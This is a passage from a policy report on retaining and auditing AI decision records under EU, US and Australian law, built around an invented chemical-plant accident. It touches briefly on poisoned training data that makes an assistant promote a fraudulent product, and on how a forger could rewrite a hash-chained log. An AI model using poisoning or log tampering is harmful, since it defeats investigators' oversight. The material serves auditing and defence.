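Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the new requirements cover an Annex III system that was on the market before the start date only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The regulation refers to "significant changes" in the system's design. A system counts as on the market once the provider has sold the first unit of that type and model. If a gas supplier bought a system in 2030 whose first unit went on sale in November 2027, the duties would not apply as long as the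 design stayed the same. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Software vendors change their products often, so how widely the logging duty applies depends heavily on what counts as a significant change in design. Replacing the model probably counts, while adding revision 7 to a document store probably doesn't. Changing the standing instructions in the prompt is harder to classify. A vendor that wanted to avoid the duty would have a reason to call each update minor, much as a US plant might call a new model a replacement in kind to avoid a review.

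### Do the duties to investigate and explain already apply?

Mahale argues that the postponement left a gap. The EU did not postpone Article 73, on serious incidents, or Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, because they are in a different chapter from the logging duty. On this view, companies have had to investigate incidents and explain decisions since 2 August 2026, but nobody has to keep the records needed to do so until December 2027.

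artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* correctly give the same start date. But the two articles cover only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules in Article 6 that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, the duties seem to cover no systems. Article 86's reference to systems "listed in Annex III" may not be enough to identify the high-risk ones, because Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk.

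The rule on older systems is an even bigger problem for Mahale's argument. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date from everything in the Act except the outright bans, unless the design changes significantly from that date on. Every system in use today was on the market before December 2027, which is probably the start date. The wording leaves some doubt because it refers to the start date of the whole chapter on high-risk systems, parts of which began to apply earlier. But the recitals refer to the date when the "relevant provisions" apply, which supports the later date. So although the Act's dates leave the gap that Mahale describes, it probably has no practical effect.

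Article 86 would be of little use to most injured workers anyway. It applies only to systems in Annex III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* excepts those under point 2, which the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes as critical infrastructure. If an AI system recommended opening a valve and a gas supplier's employee breathed in gas as a result, the employee could not use Article 86 to get an explanation. Where the right does apply, the deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision but, as Mahale notes, does not have to explain how the system produced its output.

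### Machinery

Different rules apply to AI in machinery, such as a system that slows a forklift when a pedestrian comes round a blind corner. The AI Act's duties would originally have applied directly to such machines, because the law on machinery was listed in Section A of Annex I. The amending regulation moved that law to Section B, so most of the Act does not apply to them directly, including the articles on logs, documentation and serious incidents.

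Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on logging and technical documentation, the provider's duty to keep logs, and the duty to report and investigate serious incidents. But they do not have to reflect Article 26, which requires deployers to keep logs, so a warehouse that uses the forklift may never have the same duty.

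The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which dates from 2023 and is due to apply from January 2027, already contains two record-keeping requirements of its own. Both are in section 1.2.1 of its Annex III, which is unrelated to Annex III of the AI Act:

- **Software tracing log:** the control system must keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software that anyone uploads after the machine goes on the market. This lasts for five years after each upload.
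- **Safety-related decisions:** some machines must record data on the decision-making of software that performs a safety function, and retain the data for one year after collection. This covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy.

The one-year rule comes closer than anything in the AI Act to requiring a record of what an AI system decided in a particular case. If an injury from the forklift came to light after eight months, the data should still exist, whereas a company that kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum period could have deleted them. The five-year log would also let investigators check whether someone had updated the pedestrian detection shortly before the accident. Another section of the regulation requires machines to collect evidence of any change to their software or configuration, authorised or unauthorised.

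It is unclear whether a forklift counts as "self-evolving" under these rules if engineers trained its model in advance and the model doesn't learn on the job. The requirements concern how manufacturers design the machine, and do not expressly forbid a warehouse from switching off the recording or erasing the data.

Under the regulation, both records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements, after a competent national authority makes a reasoned request. An accident investigator usually has a different question, such as why the forklift failed to slow down when a pedestrian stepped out. The answer might also show whether the machine met the requirements, but an investigator from another body could not assume a right to use the data. It is also unclear whether the manufacturer may use the data for its own investigation. The more sensible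 reading is that the restriction limits what an authority can demand, because a ban on learning from accidents would defeat the purpose of a safety law.

### Workplace records in the United States

OSHA has no record-keeping rule specific to AI, so US employers must follow older rules written for injuries, chemicals and equipment. They must keep injury and illness records for five years after the end of the calendar year the records cover, so an entry for March 2029 must be kept until the end of 2034. Under the process safety rule, employers must also keep incident reports for five years and hazard analyses for as long as the process exists.

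Another OSHA rule (29 CFR 1910.1020) generally requires employers to keep some records of exposure to toxic substances even longer, for at least 30 years, because diseases can take decades to develop. These records include measurements of harmful substances in workplace air, so some of the readings from the plant's gas detectors might qualify. Those readings could then be kept decades longer than the AI system's log.

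If the release happened at a US plant and the worker's lung damage was discovered eight months later, investigators could expect to find the hazard analysis and perhaps the gas readings. They might not find an incident report, because nobody noticed the release and it may have been too small to require an investigation. No OSHA rule would specifically have required the plant to keep the prompt, the recommendation or the image of the supervisor's screen, so the plant could have deleted them the next day unless another duty applied, such as preserving evidence for a lawsuit.

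US law would thus require evidence of the worker's exposure and illness to be kept for much longer than the AI Act requires for logs, but it would not require keeping the evidence that connects the exposure to the AI system. Even when an employer writes an incident report, the five-year rule covers the report and not the underlying logs, so anyone who doubted the report's conclusions two years later might have nothing to check them against.

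### Periods and start dates

The AI Act entries below apply only to high-risk systems and, in general, not to older systems whose design stays the same.

| Record | Who has the duty | Period | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system's logs (AI Act, Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs under its control | An appropriate period of at least six months | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I, Section A) |
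| Technical documentation (AI Act, Articles 11 and 18) | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Same as for logs |
| Report of a serious incident (AI Act, Article 73) | Provider | No retention period; due within 15, 10 or 2 days | 2 August 2026 on paper; probably the same as for logs in practice |
| Software tracing log (Machinery Regulation) | Manufacturer, through the machine's design | Five years after each upload | January 2027 |
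| Data on safety-related decisions (Machinery Regulation) | Manufacturer, through the machine's design | One year after collection | January 2027 |
| Further AI records for machinery (delegated acts) | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | By 2 August 2028 |
| US injury and illness records | Employer | Five years after the end of the calendar year | In force |
| US process safety incident report | Employer | Five years | In force |
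| US process hazard analysis | Employer | Life of the process | In force |
| US records of exposure to toxic substances | Employer | Generally at least 30 years | In force |
| AI system's logs under OSHA rules | Nobody specifically | None | No rule |

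## Auditability: keeping records intact and open to examination

Keeping a log for ten years achieves little if investigators have good reason to doubt it. The chemical plant and the AI vendor each store part of the record of the 09:54 decision, and each would benefit if the other were found at fault. Outsiders therefore need a right to see the records and a way to detect changes to them.

### A hash chain with three entries

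A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, called a hash, that works like a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. The widely used function SHA-256 produces hashes 64 characters long, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries from the plant's log, with invented hashes of only four characters:

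| Entry | Text | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:54:03: retrieved isolation procedure, revision 6 | None | 4c1e |
| 2 | 09:54:09: recommended reopening the valve | 4c1e | a97b |
| 3 | 09:54:19: supervisor's account approved | a97b | 30d2 |

The software calculates the hash of entry 2 from its text together with the stored 4c1e, so the result depends on entry 1 as well. Anyone with the log can check it by recalculating every hash. Suppose that, after the accident, someone changes "revision 6" to "revision 7" to hide the outdated procedure:

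1. The hash of entry 1 changes to 81f5. Entry 2 still contains 4c1e, so the check fails.
2. If the forger writes 81f5 into entry 2, the hash of entry 2 changes to 2b60. Entry 3 still contains a97b, so the check fails there instead.
3. If the forger also writes 2b60 into entry 3, its hash changes to c7e8. No later entry refers to it, so the whole chain passes.

The check detects when someone edits, inserts or removes an entry in the middle and leaves the rest alone, but not when they rewrite the whole log, which takes a computer seconds even for a long one. Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If someone deletes entry 3, the first two still form a valid chain, with no record of the approval.

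Anyone who had kept a copy of 30d2 elsewhere would notice either change. The plant could send its newest hash to a regulator or an insurer every hour. They could learn nothing useful about the gas or the supervisor from the hash, but a forger could then escape detection only by changing entries written since the last hash was sent.

Even with outside copies, a chain protects a record only from the moment the software writes it. If the log contains a summary that wrongly puts the readings from all three gas detectors below the limit, that summary gets a valid hash like any other entry. If an engineer bypasses a gas alarm and the software doesn't log it, the chain has no gap. Investigators could find these faults only by comparing the log with an independent source, such as the raw detector data or the alarm's settings.

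### Signatures, time stamps and custody

A digital signature connects a record to whoever signed it. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the vendor signs each hash, the plant can't forge the vendor's entries, and the vendor can't easily disown them. But the vendor can still rewrite its own log and sign the new version.

An external time stamp makes it harder to change a record later without detection. An outside service signs the record's hash together with the current time, which proves that the record existed by then. The stamp doesn't prove when the recorded event took place. If an entry about an event at 09:54 has a stamp from 11:30, investigators should ask what happened in between.

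A custody record lists who collected the evidence, when and from where, and everyone who has held it since. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the usual practice of hashing evidence on collection, storing it where nobody can alter it and logging every transfer. This works well for a model's parameters, which stay the same. The plant's document store keeps changing, so a copy made at 15:00 may differ from what the store held at 09:54. Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard custody of evidence that changes like this as an unsolved problem.

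### Signing inside protected hardware

*A Workflow for Full Traceability of AI Decisions* (Wenzel, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to prevent anyone from accessing the signing key. Its record is called a "decision bill of materials", after a manufacturer's parts list, and has two parts. One describes how the provider trained the model, including the data, settings, software versions and test results. The other covers a single decision and records the input, the model's raw output, the threshold that turned this output into a yes or no, the time, and a hash of the training record. The hash lets an investigator trace the decision back to the data used to train the model.

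The model runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor whose contents neither the rest of the computer nor its administrator can read or change. The program that makes the decision also signs the record there. In the prototype, a separate service creates the signing key and gives it only to the approved program, so the vendor never sees it.

Wenzel and colleagues consider eight threats and conclude that the design blocks four, including attempts to swap the stored model or to alter a decision on its way to the user. It can't prevent poisoned training data, tampering with the training process or deceptive inputs, but it leaves evidence that would help investigators trace them. It does nothing about the eighth, in which attackers extract private information from the model. They exclude side-channel attacks, which extract secrets indirectly, for example from a chip's timing.

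The team's prototype was an app, trained on 8,468 images, that judges from a photograph whether a mushroom is poisonous. They did not evaluate this version because they had no graphics processors with the necessary protection, and the large number of image files caused problems with the encryption. Instead, they measured the speed of a simpler version that uses a table of mushroom features. It took 157 times as long to run in the protected area as in an ordinary software container, and 325 times as long as directly on the machine. Setup, such as loading software and data, took almost 99% of the time, so the slowdown would probably be smaller for longer training runs.

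This shows that the workflow can run. Wenzel and colleagues report no attempts to attack it, and they don't say how much longer a single decision takes. That delay matters more to the plant than training time. The "full" traceability covers only the model, not the gas detectors, the screen or the supervisor.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a cheaper approach that hashes and signs training records without protected hardware. It supports only pre-approved workflows, and outsiders have to trust whoever runs the training platform.

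### What the plant, the vendor and a regulator could each conclude

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access to an AI system. White-box access gives investigators the model's parameters, training data and development history. Grey-box access covers records of the system's use, such as logs, prompts and retrieved documents, but not the model's internals. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and whatever else investigators can observe from outside. In practice, investigators often have a mixture, such as logs without the prompts.

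In one example, a financial adviser's AI assistant promotes a fraudulent product. The provider traces this behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm using the assistant reaches a medium-confidence finding, partly by showing that a suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator can demonstrate the harmful behaviour but has low confidence about its cause.

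The table applies these levels to the version of the plant's accident in which revision 7 of the procedure had replaced revision 6.

| Party | Access | What it could conclude | What it could not settle alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Grey-box | The system read revision 6 after revision 7 came into force, and never looked up the work permit | Whether something in the model's training made it less likely to check permits |
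| Vendor | White-box | The same model, given the stored prompt, recommends reopening again | Whether revision 6 was still in force, and what the supervisor saw |
| Regulator, before it obtains any records | Black-box | The valve opened while a worker was replacing a gasket, and the system as it runs now makes similar recommendations in tests | Which revision the system read, and whether the vendor has changed the model since |

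Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect confidence to fall as access goes from white-box to black-box. That makes sense for faults inside a model, like the poisoned training in their example. But the fault at the plant was in its document store and change-review form, so the plant could explain the accident better than the vendor, despite knowing less about the model. A provider could accurately report that its model worked correctly and still leave out the cause.

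They also recommend that a report state what level of access each claim is based on. Readers of a joint report could then see that "the model worked correctly" is based on the vendor's access, while "the procedure was out of date" is based on the plant's.

### Who may demand the records

A regulator that can compel companies to hand over logs has grey-box rather than black-box access. Under the EU's AI Act, market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with the law, can demand a high-risk system's technical documentation and the logs under the provider's control. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. These powers don't cover a plant's system unless it is high-risk.

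In the United States, the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. But investigators still need to know what to ask for. Tesla, for example, said for years that it could not find certain crash data.

Injured workers can go to court under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. Under a correction of May 2026, it covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The worker at the plant could sue the AI vendor, or the plant itself if it had developed the system for its own use.

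A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. According to the Directive's recitals, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, this includes documents the defendant has to create by compiling material it already has. Courts can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable way, so a vendor might have to do more than hand over a very long log.

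Normally, the worker must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The Directive eases this burden in several situations:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- It presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to the recitals, this includes a product that lacks logging required by law.
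- It presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.
- If the claimant faces excessive difficulties, for example because proof would require explaining an AI system's inner workings, it is enough to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The vendor might show, for example, that its model was sound and the plant had failed to update the procedure.

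These rules don't fully deal with deleted logs. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a vendor that lawfully deleted its logs before anyone sued could argue it has nothing to disclose. The presumption about logging covers products that lack the means to log, not companies that logged and then deleted, and it will matter little for AI systems until the AI Act's logging duties begin. Yet a worker whose injury took years to appear can sue up to 25 years after the product went on the market, long after the minimum period for keeping logs has ended. The worker would probably have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulties, and would still need some evidence that a defect was likely.

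Another gap is that the Directive leaves disclosure of records by third parties, such as the plant, to national law. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), Germany's new law fills this gap by letting courts order third parties, such as suppliers, software providers and authorities, to disclose evidence. A third party that refuses may face penalties, but its refusal creates no presumption of a defect. In a case against the vendor, a German court could therefore order the plant to disclose its permit records.

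Other countries have been slower. Ireland had published no draft law by 4 December 2026, although its government expected to meet the 9 December deadline (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Spain was still at an early stage in October (Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). In the UK, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on treating software and AI as products (Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026).

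### A union's right to inspect in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales has passed a law that would help workers' representatives examine AI systems without going to court. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, the law covers any "digital work system", meaning an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or an online platform. Employers must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that these systems do not put workers' health and safety at risk.

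Union officials with an entry permit can already inspect a digital work system if they suspect a breach of safety law. Under the new law, they can also require the employer to give them reasonable assistance to access and inspect it. This is significant because officials will learn very little from looking at a server if they have no login and nobody to explain the log.

The new power was not yet in force in mid-2026. The law received assent on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions for developing guidelines have started. The power can't begin until at least a month after the regulator publishes those guidelines, and SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* describes a consultation that has not yet produced a public draft. In July, LegalVision's *WHS And OHS Regulatory Update* (2026) described the expanded powers as already available, but the regulator's account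 is more authoritative.

Permit holders will have to give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. Even 48 hours would give an employer time to rewrite an unprotected log, so the plant's hourly hashes would be more useful to a union if it received them too. Under NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), the state's Industrial Relations Commission can settle disputes between the employer and the union about entry.

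### Secrecy, surveillance, cost and liability

Employers opposed the New South Wales law partly because of what union officials might see. In HR Leader's *The legal implications of the Digital Work Systems Bill*, the head of the Business Council of Australia objected to "intrusive union access to their digital documents". An employment lawyer noted concerns that inspections could damage employers' IT systems. The requirements for a suspected breach and advance notice partly address these objections, and the guidelines could limit inspections further.

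Trade secrets are a stronger objection when investigators need the model itself. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts can restrict who sees a document or attends a hearing, or release only a redacted version. German courts can also appoint an expert to assess whether evidence such as source code or training data needs to stay confidential. At first, only the other side's lawyers can see this evidence. But third parties in Germany can refuse to disclose their trade secrets, so a vendor could more easily refuse if the worker sued somebody else. Secrecy would matter less for the plant's accident because the most useful evidence was an isolation procedure and a work permit, neither of which belonged to the vendor.

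Detailed records can also be used to monitor workers. A log of how long the supervisor spent on each screen might help explain an accident, but a manager could also use it to rank supervisors by speed. *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the Australian Council of Trade Unions complained to a Senate inquiry in November 2026 about both intrusive monitoring and opaque decisions. Better records could make decisions less opaque but could also make the monitoring more intrusive.

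Limits on use can reduce this conflict. The plant could record the screen only while a recommendation is open and agree with the union not to use the records for performance reviews. Cockpit recorders are a precedent. US law forbids the NTSB to release the audio to the public, though the agency publishes relevant parts of the transcript. The amended AI Act also leaves in force EU workers' rights under data protection law (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). But limits can be too strict. If only a product regulator may open the records, as one reading of the EU's Machinery Regulation suggests, accident investigators can't learn from them.

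A hash chain adds almost no overhead to a log, whereas protected hardware could slow a system considerably. Giving outsiders access to the records costs money. The law firm Lander & Rogers warns that employers in New South Wales may have to change their IT, procurement and record-keeping, and that a system used in several jurisdictions may fall under different privacy laws. An employer could avoid some of this work by requiring exportable records when it buys the system.

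Fear of liability is harder to address, because a detailed log can help the other side win. The Directive's presumptions make it risky for a vendor to withhold evidence, and Matheson already advises companies to preserve key safety records. The incentive is weaker for employers, who are usually not defendants under the Directive, and for anyone who never created the record or deleted it lawfully. Only a clear duty to keep records would cover those cases.

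### Independent audits

Most of these rights arise only after someone has been hurt or suspects a breach. *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (2021), by Gregory Falco, Ben Shneiderman and colleagues, was an early proposal for routine checks. Independent auditors would check highly automated systems for a risk assessment before use, an audit trail during operation, and compliance with the law wherever they operate. They argued that general principles for AI were often too costly to put into practice and enforce, and that audits would be more practical.

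Parts of this idea have since appeared in law. The AI Act requires risk management and logging for high-risk systems, but lets most providers of systems listed in Annex III assess their own compliance. In New South Wales, an inspector could ask a government agency whether it has audits or other tools to check that its safeguards work, according to Mondaq's *Managing The Use Of Digital Work Systems In Government Agencies*. The agency may do these checks itself or with the system's supplier, so the auditor does not have to be independent. A review of Australia's national model safety laws proposes only monitoring AI for opportunities to regulate it, according to Holding Redlich's *Five Key Recommendations For Work Health And Safety Laws* (2026).

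Wenzel and colleagues suggest that AI systems could occasionally send decision records to a central authority, much as medical regulators track products already in use. The frequency of checks would matter a great deal. An annual audit would probably have missed the outdated procedure at the plant, because revision 7 took effect only 15 days before the accident. An automatic daily comparison between the document store and the official register would have found it on the first day. An independent auditor could then check once a year that the comparison was running and that someone acted on its warnings.

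## Rules that already keep some AI systems out of safety functions

Some regulators and standards bodies discourage companies from using certain kinds of AI for critical tasks at all, whereas logs and audits help people supervise AI that a company has already decided to use. The clearest examples come from drug manufacturing, industrial control, aviation and safety equipment engineering. None of these rules is currently binding law. The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation are binding, but they set requirements for AI in safety functions rather than excluding it.

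### Medicine manufacture

Companies that make medicines for the EU must follow its guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, published a draft addition on AI, *Annex 22*. The draft covers critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, and allows only static, deterministic AI models in them.

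A static model's parameters stay fixed after training, while a dynamic model keeps learning in operation. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, but a probabilistic model may not. The drafters concluded that generative AI and large language models (LLMs) "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

The draft would exclude language models by name, but this doesn't strictly follow from its two conditions, that a model be static and deterministic. A language model could meet both. A company can freeze a model's parameters, and Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a language model after making its server batch-invariant.

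Other models can do critical work under several conditions. For a model that sorts photographs of tablets into "accept" and "reject", an expert in the process would have to approve a description of what the model is for. Staff would have to test it on data not used in its training, and it would have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If its confidence score for an answer is very low, the company should consider having it output "undecided". After any change to the model or the process around it, the company has to consider retesting the model and justify a decision not to. Companies can still use LLMs for non-critical work if a qualified person is responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

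The draft also lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. In return, the company has to monitor that person's training and consistency, and may need to have them check every output. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by a compliance consultant, describes an error that such checks missed. A client's AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems, and quality staff approved each rating. At one packaging site, the ratings were always low or medium. The model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, so it gave a low rating when words such as "sterile" were missing. Each rating looked plausible, and the consultant found the error only by comparing several months of them.

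The text was still a draft on 4 November 2026 and may change. The EU's medicines agency, EMA (2026), reported receiving about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. Industry associations want companies to be allowed to use LLMs in critical applications if they manage the risks. One of them, ISPE, objected that allowing only static models would restrict innovation. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop in June and July 2026 on whether guardrails, such as checks that catch fabricated data, could make LLMs acceptable. One question for the experts was whether some critical decisions would remain unsuitable for LLMs regardless of guardrails and oversight.

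In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) thinks the exclusion may not survive. The final annex will matter beyond Europe whatever it contains, because the EU expects manufacturers that export to it to meet its GMP guidelines.

The draft gives no explicit reason for the exclusions. Its two conditions suggest concerns about unpredictable behaviour and verification, since test results are poor evidence about a model that has since changed. Drapeau adds other difficulties with LLMs, including the limited ability to reconstruct why a model produced an output. EMA asked the workshop's experts whether guardrails do enough for traceability and auditability. Traceability is therefore part of the debate about relaxing the exclusion, but the draft does not base the exclusion on it.

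### Industrial control systems

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the control system at the invented chemical plant. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the United States and Australia, issued joint guidance on using AI in operational technology. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

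The reason it gives is that LLMs can fabricate plausible but false information, and an operator who believes that information may create unsafe conditions. A separate recommendation is to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the system's response. When AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

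The guidance treats auditability as a different problem. An AI system's decisions can be hard to trace or explain, which complicates regulatory audits. The guidance proposes better logging, including a separate identity for the AI system so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of staff and other machines. It does not tell companies to remove a system whose decisions are hard to trace.

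Many uses of AI remain acceptable. Small, pre-trained predictive models can run inside a controller to detect anomalies or help keep equipment in a known safe state. LLMs typically belong in a company's business network, where they can work on data exported from the plant. If an AI system only makes recommendations, engineers can review them through the existing process for changes. A system that actively controls equipment needs safety thresholds, points at which people can intervene, and a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

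All of this advice is voluntary. The wording "almost certainly should not" also leaves room for exceptions, though the guidance doesn't describe what evidence would justify one.

### Aviation

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. It published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

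EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. A Level 1 system assists a person, for example by suggesting a route. A Level 2 system works with a person and, where EASA's guidance permits, can take some decisions automatically under human oversight.

 At Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation, the person may be in another place or absent altogether.

The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace reports that it is also limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA plans to add generative AI and other techniques later. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone website, lists further exclusions:

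- systems whose failure could be catastrophic;
- systems that continue to learn in operation;
- hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning, if it has a high impact on safety;
- AI tools for verification that lack an independent human check.

Systems in scope would need a risk assessment, with stricter assurance for more serious hazards. For example, an assistant that suggests how to resolve a conflict between two aircraft would have to explain its suggestion to air traffic controllers and let the controllers override it instantly.

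If these specifications leave a system out, a developer can't use them to show that the system is acceptable, but the system isn't forbidden. EASA has already applied its earlier AI guidance to certification projects through special conditions, so the specifications may not be the only route to approval.

The proposal isn't binding yet. Comments closed on 10 February 2026, and EASA (2026) still called it a notice of proposed amendment in a paper for a September 2026 conference. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the specifications to the rules for particular parts of aviation. It has also consulted on guidance for Level 3 systems, so it evidently doesn't see every limit as permanent.

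The most likely reason for the exclusions is that the systems are hard to verify. 120magl describes fully autonomous flight control as excluded "for now" and lists immature assurance methods among the challenges. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) expects systems that adapt while running to be hard to certify for safety-related functions until engineers better understand how to assure them.

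The pilots' association ECA does raise traceability in this debate. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. EASA's stated reason is different.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, which is safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a hazard. An example is an interlock that keeps the plant's valve shut while a work permit is in force. Engineers work out how much the interlock has to reduce the risk and assign it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the limits for a safety function that has to act no more than once a year.

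| Level | Must fail on fewer than | Tests without a failure needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The last column follows from simple probability. A function that fails on 1 in 100 demands would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing 300 tests in a row. The plant's AI system passed 50 tests, which rules out only failure rates above about 6%. That result holds only if the tests resemble real demands, but the plant's engineers had written all 50 from an outdated procedure.

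The failure limits in IEC 61508 apply mainly to random hardware faults. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, so the standard also rates software techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). The 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 and above. This entry covers only the use of AI to correct faults, and developers may still use the technique if they justify it and the assessor agrees. Software that reconfigures itself while running has the same rating, and a model that continues to learn in operation raises a similar problem.

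ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals with modern AI more directly. It divides AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is sufficient.

The report also distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that affects the function indirectly or is fully separated from it. A company can use AI more freely if conventional equipment keeps the outcome safe, for example by blocking any command outside fixed limits. The Military Aviation Authority describes a similar design, in which safety monitors built with traditional techniques limit what the whole system can do.

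A technical report contains guidance rather than requirements. ISO and IEC began work on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set requirements. IEC 61508 is also voluntary, but regulators give related standards some legal weight. For example, IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants, and OSHA has recognised the American version as good engineering practice. OSHA's process safety rule requires employers to document that their equipment complies with such practice.

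The technical report's limits are based mainly on verification, since Class III consists of technology that engineers cannot adequately assure with known methods. The report also discusses transparency, but as one of several risk factors. The table in IEC 61508 gives no reason for its rating of AI, though predictable behaviour and a testable design are among the properties the standard calls for in safety software.

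### Which reasons the rules rest on

In the table, "implied" means that the limits fit the reason but the rule does not clearly state it.

| Rules | Missing traceability | Unpredictable behaviour | Inability to verify in advance | Insufficient human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | No | Implied | Implied | No |
| Guidance on operational technology | No, a separate audit problem | Stated, as unreliability | No | Stated, for active control |
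| EASA's proposal | No, though a pilots' association raised it | Implied | Implied | Implied by the limit to Levels 1 and 2 |
| IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No, though transparency is a risk factor | Implied | Stated in the technical report | No |

None of these exclusions depends on whether investigators could reconstruct a decision. Even if the plant kept every prompt, screen image and permit for ten years, its language model would be no more acceptable under Annex 22. The annex requires companies to record which features influenced a model's decisions during testing, but does not require this for each decision in production. A static, deterministic model could therefore meet the annex's conditions even if investigators could not later recover the path to a particular decision. The existing GMP annex on computerised systems might still require some of the records.

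Traceability can help a system qualify indirectly, by providing evidence of the reliability that IEC 61508 is concerned with. The standard lets engineers argue that a component is proven in use, but only if they have a documented operating history.

### The plant's system as adviser and as operator

The four sets of rules would treat the plant's language model quite differently. Annex 22 and EASA's proposal don't apply to a chemical plant, so their entries below are analogies.

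| Rules | If it recommended opening the valve | If it opened the valve itself |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | Excluded if the decision is critical | Excluded |
| Guidance on operational technology | Acceptable with safeguards if the supervisor makes the decision | Almost certainly excluded |
| EASA's proposal | Outside the specifications, which don't yet cover generative AI | Outside the specifications |
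| IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Possible if separate equipment provides the protection | Possible on the same condition, but not as the safety function itself |

The supervisor's approval would probably not make the language model acceptable under the draft Annex 22. The draft's human review provisions cover models that inform a person's decision in critical applications, which suggests that an application can remain critical even when a person makes the decision. The plant could use a static, deterministic model in either role if it met the other conditions.

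Human approval matters much more under the guidance on operational technology. But when the supervisor approves in nine seconds, most of the decision is left to the model. The plant would follow the guidance more convincingly if the supervisor independently checked the permit and the detectors before approving.

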